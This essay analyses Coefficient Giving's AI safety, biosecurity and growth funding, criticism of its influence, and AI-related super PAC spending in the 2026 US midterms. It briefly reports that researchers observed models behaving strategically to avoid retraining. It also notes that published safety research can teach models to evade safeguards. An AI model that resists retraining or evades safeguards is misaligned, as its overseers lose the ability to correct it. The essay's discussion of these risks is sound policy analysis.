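In 2025 Coefficient Giving set out its reasoning in three essays. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, and Emily Oehlsen, now its president, begin with the case for progress. A new idea can help everyone, but its inventor captures only a small part of the benefit, so companies and governments invest too little in finding new ideas. Berger and Oehlsen cite an estimate by the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers that each dollar spent on research and development returns about $14 to society.

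They also argue that safety is itself a kind of progress, a point they take from Jason Crawford, a leading advocate of "progress studies", a movement that looks for ways to speed up science and growth. Other things being equal, a safer technology is a better one. Self-driving cars, for example, became more useful largely by becoming safer. New capabilities can also make new safety measures possible. Cheap genetic sequencing now lets scientists look for unknown pathogens in wastewater.

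But other things are often not equal. A test that makes a medicine safer may also delay it, and calling the test progress doesn't show whether the delay is worthwhile. Berger and Oehlsen accept this and describe several conflicts between safety and progress. Baseless safety fears have held back vaccines and genetically modified crops. But they think the US government may have been careless in 2017, when it lifted a ban on funding experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous. It restored the ban in May 2025. The hardest conflict arises because nobody knows in advance what a discovery will lead to. Quantum mechanics made possible much of modern medicine and computing, as well as nuclear weapons.

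Berger and Oehlsen think the median outcome of AI is likely to be very good, but Coefficient Giving spends most of its AI budget on preventing the worst outcomes. They justify this by arguing that those outcomes are extremely bad, that companies do far too little about them, and that Coefficient Giving is tiny compared with the AI industry.

Spending figures illustrate the third reason. Companies spent over $200 billion on AI data centers in 2024. Philanthropists spent between $450 million and $750 million on AI safety that year, judging by a comparison with climate funding in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). An extra $100 million would have increased data center spending by at most 0.05 percent, but philanthropic safety spending by 13 to 22 percent. So a donor who expects AI to turn out well can still do more good by funding work to prevent an unlikely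 disaster, as long as that work is effective.

The same reasoning supports some spending on benefits of AI that don't attract investors. Coefficient Giving has funded the Nobel laureate David Baker to design vaccines with AI, including for syphilis. It leaves chatbots and coding tools to companies, which already have strong reasons to build them.

### A test for AI rules

The second essay, Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, applies this reasoning to regulation. Berger and Oehlsen want rules to be proportionate to the risk, and they often find rules against smaller harms too restrictive. They are usually skeptical of any AI regulation that they don't expect to reduce the worst risks. But they think governments should act now, and their examples of valuable proposals include California's SB 53 and a bipartisan bill in Congress, the Preserving American Dominance in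 AI Act.

A law can be proportionate without addressing the worst risks. A legislature might pass a cheap rule against biased hiring software because it is proportionate to the harm, but the funder would probably not support it because it would have no effect on dangers like engineered pandemics. Focusing on the worst risks makes sense for an organization that has chosen to specialize in catastrophes, but it is a poor way to judge whether a law is good, because legislatures are also responsible for ordinary harms.

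The test also requires the funder to identify which rules reduce the worst risks, which Muehlhauser couldn't do in 2020. Five years later, Berger and Oehlsen quoted his doubt and still described expert disagreement as substantial. By then, however, researchers had observed some of the predicted problems, including models that behaved strategically to avoid retraining. This evidence makes the danger more credible, but it is less useful for judging whether a particular law would help.

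### The 20 percent rule

Coefficient Giving's clearest attempt to balance progress and safety is in metascience, the study of how to fund and do research more effectively. Better methods would speed up biology, including work that could help someone make a deadly virus. In his report, Clancy favored faster science if one sets aside the most extreme disasters. But the funder's biosecurity team believes the forecasts he used badly underestimate the danger, and Berger and Oehlsen find the team's view unusually plausible.

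As a compromise, they spend about 20 percent of the metascience portfolio on work that should help biosecurity. They believe this is enough to make the whole portfolio good for biosecurity on balance.

Whether it is enough depends on two quantities. Let h be the harm to biosecurity from an average dollar of ordinary metascience, and b the benefit to biosecurity from a dollar of the reserved work. The portfolio helps on balance if 0.2b is greater than 0.8h, which means

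b > 4h

Each reserved dollar must therefore do more than four times as much good as an ordinary dollar does harm. That is plausible, since most improvements to research funding have little to do with dangerous viruses. But the reserved grants only have to help biosecurity, not be the best available for it, so b is smaller than it could be.

Outsiders could check the 20 percent if the funder published the size of the portfolio and labeled each grant that counted. Nobody can check the balance between b and h this way, because Berger and Oehlsen estimate neither and any harm might come through a discovery made decades later. A yearly public verdict from the biosecurity team would be a better safeguard than the percentage, because that team has the strongest reason to object.

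A fixed share does have the advantage that colleagues who disagree greatly about the danger of engineered pandemics can still agree on it. If such pandemics are more likely than Clancy's forecasters thought, faster biology does more harm but biosecurity work also does more good, so the ratio between the two may stay about the same.

The rule covers biology, but growth policy can also speed up AI. The funder supports skilled immigration partly to help the United States and other democracies attract the best AI researchers. In 2023 Muehlhauser was unsure whether this was wise, because those researchers might advance AI faster in America than elsewhere.

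### Grants to people who disagree

The funder also tries to guard against its own mistakes by supporting people who contradict it and each other. In 2024 Politico discussed two papers from groups that the funder had supported. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, while the other, from RAND, found that current models didn't substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The funder also held an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged the funder's views.

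Coefficient Giving welcomed applicants from across the political spectrum in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. Applicants could seek grants for policy research that would either develop a proposed policy or make the case that it would be unworkable or unwise.

This openness is real, but the funder set its limits. Applicants could dispute how likely a catastrophe was or how to prevent one, but their work had to be relevant to catastrophic risk. Someone who thought AI policy should focus on jobs or discrimination would normally have had to seek funding elsewhere.

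### Watney's case for capable institutions

Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announces that Watney oversees US AI policy, government relations and the Abundance and Growth Fund, which Clancy runs. Muehlhauser helped recruit him and now concentrates on international policy. Putting both halves of the funder's domestic policy work under Watney makes it harder for the growth staff and the AI policy staff to ignore each other, but it also means that a single mistaken view could affect both programs.

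In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026), Watney says he doesn't expect one great law or treaty to solve the problem. Two or three years ago, he writes, AI safety researchers generally wanted models to learn from published safety research so that the models would understand what people wanted from them. Many now want to keep that research out of the training data because it can teach models how to evade the safeguards it describes. A law requiring the earlier approach would have locked in what now looks like a mistake.

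Watney would therefore build institutions that can learn quickly and correct themselves, an approach close to radical optionality. He sees essentially no downside to the larger CAISI that the Institute for Progress recommends, and he thinks inertia and lack of political interest are why it doesn't exist already. He would also like an independent body to investigate AI accidents and near misses, as the National Transportation Safety Board does with plane crashes. A separate "frontier capabilities observatory" would use very large amounts of computing power to find out how much harm the strongest models could do when used by experts. This would help because ordinary tests can underestimate a model.

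Watney expects the important laws to pass in short bursts. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States created NASA, the research agency now called DARPA and a major education program within about a year. He wants well-examined proposals ready before an AI crisis creates a similar opening. But laws passed in a crisis tend to last, as most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary powers did, and legislators may not return to the subject for years. The drafts should therefore include ways to correct the laws after they pass.

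Watney combines AI policy with growth policy because both need competent government. Officials who can respond quickly when AI exposes a weakness in biological defenses can probably also speed up trials of AI-designed drugs. If AI suggests many more promising drugs, slow and expensive trials will hold back more of them. He also thinks voters may not support a lasting AI policy unless they see practical benefits from it.

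But the legal powers and expert staff that make an agency capable would also let officials misuse it more effectively, such as by blocking a competitor's model. Watney recognizes this risk and wants Congress to have more staff to oversee the government's own use of AI. He also wants support from both parties, so that a new administration revises the institutions it inherits instead of dismantling them.

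Timing is a bigger problem. Watney reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance of AI starting to improve itself within 12 to 24 months. He says that if evidence of danger arrives quickly, he and his colleagues should be ready, in a couple of years, to support measures that would seem radical today. If the researchers are right, that may be too late. He hopes to shorten the process, for example by building technical organizations outside government and moving them into it later.

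### What the money pays for

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has grown faster than it expected. In March 2026, Berger wrote that the funder's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* later reported commitments of $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

| Program | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
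|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million committed so far |

The first row covers technical research, security, and efforts to bring people and organizations into the field. It doesn't include spending on promoting regulation, though some of the field-building money may help people start careers in policy. Technical safety alone received $157 million in 2025. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Staff have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that work against their users, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

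Published grant records show some of the policy spending. The largest grant in the table below appears in Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025), and others appear in records that Coefficient Giving published under its old name, Open Philanthropy.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million over two years | General support for a think tank on AI policy | Good Ventures |
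| RAND | $6 million | Its center for technology and security policy | Open Philanthropy |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $3 million over two years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | $2.5 million | Technology policy training, China studies and other work | Good Ventures |
| Safe AI Forum | $1.2 million | AI policy work | Open Philanthropy |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $552,500 | Research and advocacy on AI safety policy | Open Philanthropy |

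These grants add up to about $25 million over more than one year. The list is incomplete, so it shows the size of some grants but not the total funding. Much of the money paid for research and training rather than campaigns for a particular law.

US law restricts lobbying by charities. A separate body, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, has paid for some advocacy with money that a count of charitable grants alone would leave out. The fund's recipients include Americans for Responsible Innovation and IFP Action, according to Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*.

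The Abundance and Growth Fund is much smaller than the AI safety program. When the funder launched it in March 2025, it planned to spend at least $120 million over three years, or $40 million a year, according to *Announcing the new leader of our Abundance and Growth Fund* (Reid, 2025). The AI safety figure for 2026 is at least 25 times that yearly amount. The fund supports housing reform, cheaper clean energy, better clinical trials and more effective government (Coefficient Giving, *Abundance and Growth*). The funder also supports progress through separate programs for medical research and for growth in poorer countries.

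The funder has also sped up its decisions so that it can spend more. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Staff approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first talking to him. He is setting up an institute to interest other mathematicians in AI safety. Requiring fewer approvals fits the funder's criticism of slow review boards, but it also leaves fewer people to notice that a grant might do harm. This matters most for the policy work that Muehlhauser found hard to judge.

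### The complaint that it is too cautious

Some advocates of AI regulation think Coefficient Giving has been tentative for too long. They argue that companies' dangerous incentives are clear without more research, and that changing them takes political pressure. They estimate that US AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate and think the ratio should be reversed. They also don't believe that waiting for the technology to settle down will lead to better laws, because they expect it to change even faster in future.

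That last argument is strong against waiting for certainty but weaker against waiting for a particular answer, such as whether a new test works. The ratio alone doesn't show much, since some problems need more study than campaigning.

People at the funder reply that public argument has limited effect while the evidence of danger remains unclear. They credit most of the practical gains so far, including company safety policies and export controls on chips, to years of work behind the scenes. They may be right about those gains, but quiet work has not produced a federal safety law. The funder has also become less tentative, and now names state and federal proposals it considers valuable, which Muehlhauser wasn't ready to do in 2020.

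### The complaint that it is too influential

Other critics think the funder has pushed Washington towards regulation. In October 2023 Politico reported that, through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service, Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that this network drew attention from AI's present harms to speculative ones and favored licensing rules that could help the leading companies.

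The funder's links to Anthropic strengthen this suspicion. Moskovitz invested in the company early. Muehlhauser was an unpaid member of Anthropic's board, with no shares in the company, when he published his 12 ideas, which included licenses for frontier models. Several of the funder's former staff, including Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, now work at Anthropic.

These links justify examining the funder's policy grants closely, but they don't show that it serves Anthropic. Some of its money goes to people who publicly criticize the company, such as Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who criticized Anthropic's weakened security standard in 2025.

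In September 2026 the attacks became more political. Trump administration officials began to denounce effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Coefficient Giving has long been the movement's largest funder. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). The movement is an easy target for a Republican administration because most of its members lean left (70 percent in a 2024 survey).

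Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety experts to the researchers who advised social media companies on disinformation, whom the group regards as censors. It objects to RAND's government funding and to the views of METR's chief executive on immigration. Neither is relevant to whether METR tests AI models well. But the group's wider question of who chooses the experts that would oversee AI companies deserves an answer.

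Concentration of funding is a more serious problem than the politics of individual researchers. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an outside digest, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, roughly 70 percent of the total from all the funders it lists. That share may fall to a little over half in 2026 as other donors expand. A funder that provides that much of a field's money has great influence over it, even if the funder welcomes disagreement, because it decides which questions people can afford to study.

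Berger and Oehlsen would answer that they are still very small next to the AI companies. That is true of total spending, but it matters less in policy research, where a few million dollars can support a think tank for years. The funder gives a better reply in its third essay of 2025, where it calls the concentration a weakness and asks other donors to correct its blind spots. It admits that it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive, and says that many of its strongest grantees want to get less than half of their money from any one source.

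Good Ventures doesn't consider itself the right donor for some conservative organizations, even ones that might do useful work on AI policy. The funder looks for other donors to support them, and its staff have said they are short of strong proposals, not money. Critics reply that people are less likely to start such groups if they know the field's largest donor may turn them down.

The gap matters because Watney wants AI policy to survive changes of government. He warns that when the public associates an idea with one political faction, the other side tends to define itself against that idea. The funder itself says conservative groups benefit from recognizably conservative donors, a role Good Ventures can't fill however much it spends.

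## Other donors and the election money on both sides

Donors other than Coefficient Giving fund work ranging from safety research to attack ads. Political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on congressional races in the 2026 midterm elections. Groups that want stronger AI rules spent $44.4 million of this, and groups that oppose most new rules spent $27.9 million.

### What each donor will pay for

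A donor can support safety research without taking a view on regulation. Paying for policy work usually means favoring some rules over others, and paying for election ads means choosing candidates as well.

| What the money buys | Who pays for it or runs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Technical research, at a time when Coefficient Giving was slow to fund more of it |
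| Advice and shared funds for other donors | Longview Philanthropy; AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled funds for donors who don't want to choose each grant |
| Policy work and public education | Anthropic | $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI rules |
| Public campaigns for a pause or a ban | Future of Life Institute | The 2023 open letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence |
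| Electing candidates who favor stronger rules | Dario Amodei and other AI company staff | Donations to political committees linked to Public First Action |
| Defeating candidates close to the AI industry | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Guardrails Alliance; Tomorrow Together |
| Opposing most new rules | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | $75 million to Leading the Future |

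Anthropic is the hardest of these donors to classify. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of AI regulation spent heavily, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the total had reached $40 million by November. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend Anthropic's money on elections.

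A restriction like this can matter less than it appears. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million and plans to spend half on public education and half on election ads. If a company then gives it $10 million for education only, the nonprofit can use the gift for that and put all of its own $20 million into ads. The restriction limits election spending only if the gift is larger than what the group would have spent on education anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the restriction limits election spending by Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors.

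### Why policy groups want several funders

The source of funding matters more for policy work than for mosquito nets, because a legislator may want to know who paid for a policy paper before deciding whether to trust it. Coefficient Giving gives this as a reason why policy groups need donors who suit their setting. A group working on European policy, for example, benefits from having recognizably European funders.

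Many groups also limit how much of their budget comes from one donor. If the limit is a share c, the group can accept c / (1 − c) dollars from its largest donor for every dollar it raises elsewhere, which is one dollar at a limit of 50 percent and 67 cents at 40 percent. A group that can't find enough other donors has to turn money down to stay independent. Coefficient Giving has sometimes offered to match outside donations to encourage its grantees to find more donors.

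Coefficient Giving says it can usually direct outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the next AI safety grants Good Ventures would make. It made this estimate while seeking donors, and outsiders can't easily check it. But it is plausible if Good Ventures turns down some strong applicants for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

Different donors may share one point of view. Coefficient Giving's staff advise more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, so a group could receive money from five people who all took the same advice. Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advise donors independently, which makes them more likely to notice a good project that the largest funder has missed.

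### Who paid for the midterm campaigns

Most of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on a race as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate.

Leading the Future, the largest network on the industry side, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's argument that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China. The network also argues that regulation entrenches established companies. Its lead committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

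*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Leading the Future network started with more than $100 million, but official filings show less. Leading the Future reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that its lead committee had received $50.3 million by the end of 2025 and had $39.3 million left. By 31 March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each. These four people had supplied more than 99 percent of the money. The rest of the $100 million may have been pledges, or gifts to an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors.

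Support for the network then weakened. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. An aide to the investor Ron Conway, another donor, said Conway regretted contributing.

Public First was set up to oppose Leading the Future. It argues that advanced AI could be catastrophic, that the leading developers need binding rules now, and that both parties should support them. It also opposes blocking state laws unless Congress provides adequate safeguards. It has one committee for Democrats and one for Republicans, each run by a former congressman from that party. Dario Amodei gave $1 million.

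Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, are populist. They object mainly to who controls AI, and they want politicians to see the industry's money as a liability. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Guardrails began in June with about $5 million from tech workers, unions and parents. The group had raised $11.7 million by October. It opposes some Democrats as well as Republicans, and other Democrats warn that this could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

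Some donors gave to candidates directly. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report from 14 October, put spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million. This is more than the $44.4 million in the November count, partly because it includes gifts from individuals, such as researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Axios that he began giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared that candidates would keep quiet about AI if a rich group threatened to campaign against them.

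### What the spending totals include

Gage's total of $72.3 million comes from Transformer's tracker and runs to 6 November. It counts independent expenditures, which are payments a group makes for ads and other campaigning without the candidate's involvement. The tracker covers selected committees with known ties to the AI industry (*About This Tracker*). The writer Molly White's tracker, which uses a different list, shows $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

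Both figures leave out money that groups raised but haven't spent on candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to nonprofits that don't disclose their donors. The federal totals also exclude state elections, where AI groups spent heavily, according to Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026).

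The safety side had spent more than the industry side by late June, and the gap had widened by the election. Fortune (2026) reported that the industry side had spent $22 million by late June and the safety side nearly $28 million. By 6 November, the industry side had added about $6 million, and the safety and populist groups had added about $16 million.

Super PACs have to report large campaign expenses within a day or two, but they can wait much longer to name their donors. By 1 December, Building the Future, a committee in the Leading the Future network that promotes data centers, had reported spending $2.51 million on one Senate candidate in South Carolina. Transformer's donor figures for the committee ran only to 30 September and showed no donations. The committee's post-election report was due on 3 December, a month after the vote.

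In May the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big had each sent more than 90 percent of their spending, over $10 million in total, to two Delaware corporations. Both were registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). If the complaint is correct, the two groups' reported expenses don't show the public who was actually paid to make the ads.

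### The New York primary

The most expensive fight was a June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, where Alex Bores, who co-authored the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

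Public First's candidate lost even though the group spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. Leading the Future defeated its target, but the winner also wants rules that the group opposes. Its spending may still have frightened other legislators, who now know that writing an AI law can bring millions of dollars in attack ads.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and 42 percent of that went to the fight over Bores. They were much more cautious afterwards. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge.

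### What the November results can show

Among November's competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most on that of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Committees in its network spent $4.8 million on her, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. The nickname suggests that the industry's support for Graham gave Andrews an issue to campaign on, though it doesn't show how many votes the issue changed.

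The results for both networks divide mostly by party. These are the general-election races that Gage names, without Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. A candidate's party therefore predicts these results much better than the candidate's backers do. The two networks opposed each other in one Florida district, where Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First spent about $857,000 on his Republican opponent. Moskowitz won, so the industry's candidate beat the safety movement's candidate even though voters supposedly turned against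 the industry that year.

All 11 of the populist groups' targets lost, which makes these groups appear the most successful, but this is weak evidence that their ads worked. The 11 include Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups targeted him, and nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that by 30 October, groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. In a strong Democratic year, the populist groups would have looked successful even if their ads had no effect. The one Democrat was Jimmy Gomez of California, whom Guardrails opposed. The swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat, but one race isn't enough to show that the ads caused it.

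Political groups can also improve their record by supporting candidates who are almost certain to win. Molly White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future was modeled. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. In competitive races, its candidates won 10 of 18, or 56 percent. White found the same pattern among AI super PACs, which won the safe races, while most of their spending in competitive races backed candidates who lost.

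The ads make the results harder to interpret. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while an ad in Texas called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". A vote won by either message doesn't show what the voter thinks about AI policy.

Local votes on data centers are better evidence of public opinion, and they went against the industry in 40 of 41 cases. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters described AI and data centers as crucial to how they voted, or at least a major influence. But people who oppose a local data center mostly cite the environment and their quality of life, according to a Gallup poll that the Campaign Legal Center quotes. They may have no view on whether companies should slow frontier research, so supporters of pacing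 could easily mistake anger about data centers for support for their own policies.

Election results also can't measure influence that works through fear. A large reserve can discourage a legislator from proposing a bill even if the group never spends it, and Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election. A donation doesn't prove that a candidate agrees with the donor. The network spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

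Legislators' beliefs about why candidates won or lost may matter more than the actual reasons. If they decide that taking the industry's money loses votes, they will probably avoid it, even if the Democrats would have won those seats anyway. Guardrails' director, Shaunna Thomas, described this perception as part of the test her group had set itself. She wanted candidates who took industry money and opposed regulation to lose, and people to see the money as a central reason. Leading the Future says it will continue through 2028.

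### Conflicts of interest

Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies, which would probably be worth more with fewer rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has a similar interest. This is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make the claims wrong. Dean Ball favored a single federal standard before he worked for an AI company, and his arguments about conflicting state laws don't depend on who pays to advertise them.

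Anthropic could gain from regulation if its rivals found the rules harder to meet. White's newsletter, Citation Needed, notes that critics accuse the company of promoting policies that would help its business. White told WYSU that the contest between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition" between OpenAI and Anthropic. The Campaign Legal Center also treats both companies as interested parties trying to shape the rules that will bind them.

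Employees who own shares in an AI company would probably lose money from a strict limit on frontier development, so their support for one is fairly good evidence that they believe in the danger. Their support for a rule that requires only safety plans and audits is weaker evidence, because such a rule would cost a large company little and could burden a smaller competitor. OpenAI's employees also pushed Brockman to withdraw money from a network that opposed regulation, which is hard to explain as loyalty to their employer.

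Safety groups have a different conflict of interest. They don't sell AI, but many depend on a few donors who believe AI is dangerous. A group whose research suggested the risk was small might find it harder to get its next grant. Public First would also be in an awkward position if it wanted a rule that hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI. The unions that support Guardrails have their own stake, since AI may change or replace their members' jobs.

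Readers can check any of these groups by asking whether it has ever supported a position that would hurt its main donors more than their rivals. For Leading the Future, that might be a national standard strict enough to slow the companies its donors own. For Public First, it might be a limit that Anthropic would reach before anyone else. A safety research group could publish evidence that a danger its donors worry about is smaller than they think.

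Outsiders can apply this check only if they know who the donors are, and both networks have nonprofit arms that don't have to name them. The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure rules, and ultimately an end to the legal right of companies and rich individuals to spend unlimited amounts on elections. The disclosure rules would be much easier to achieve. They would let voters see who had paid for an ad before they voted, though they wouldn't remove anyone's conflict of interest.
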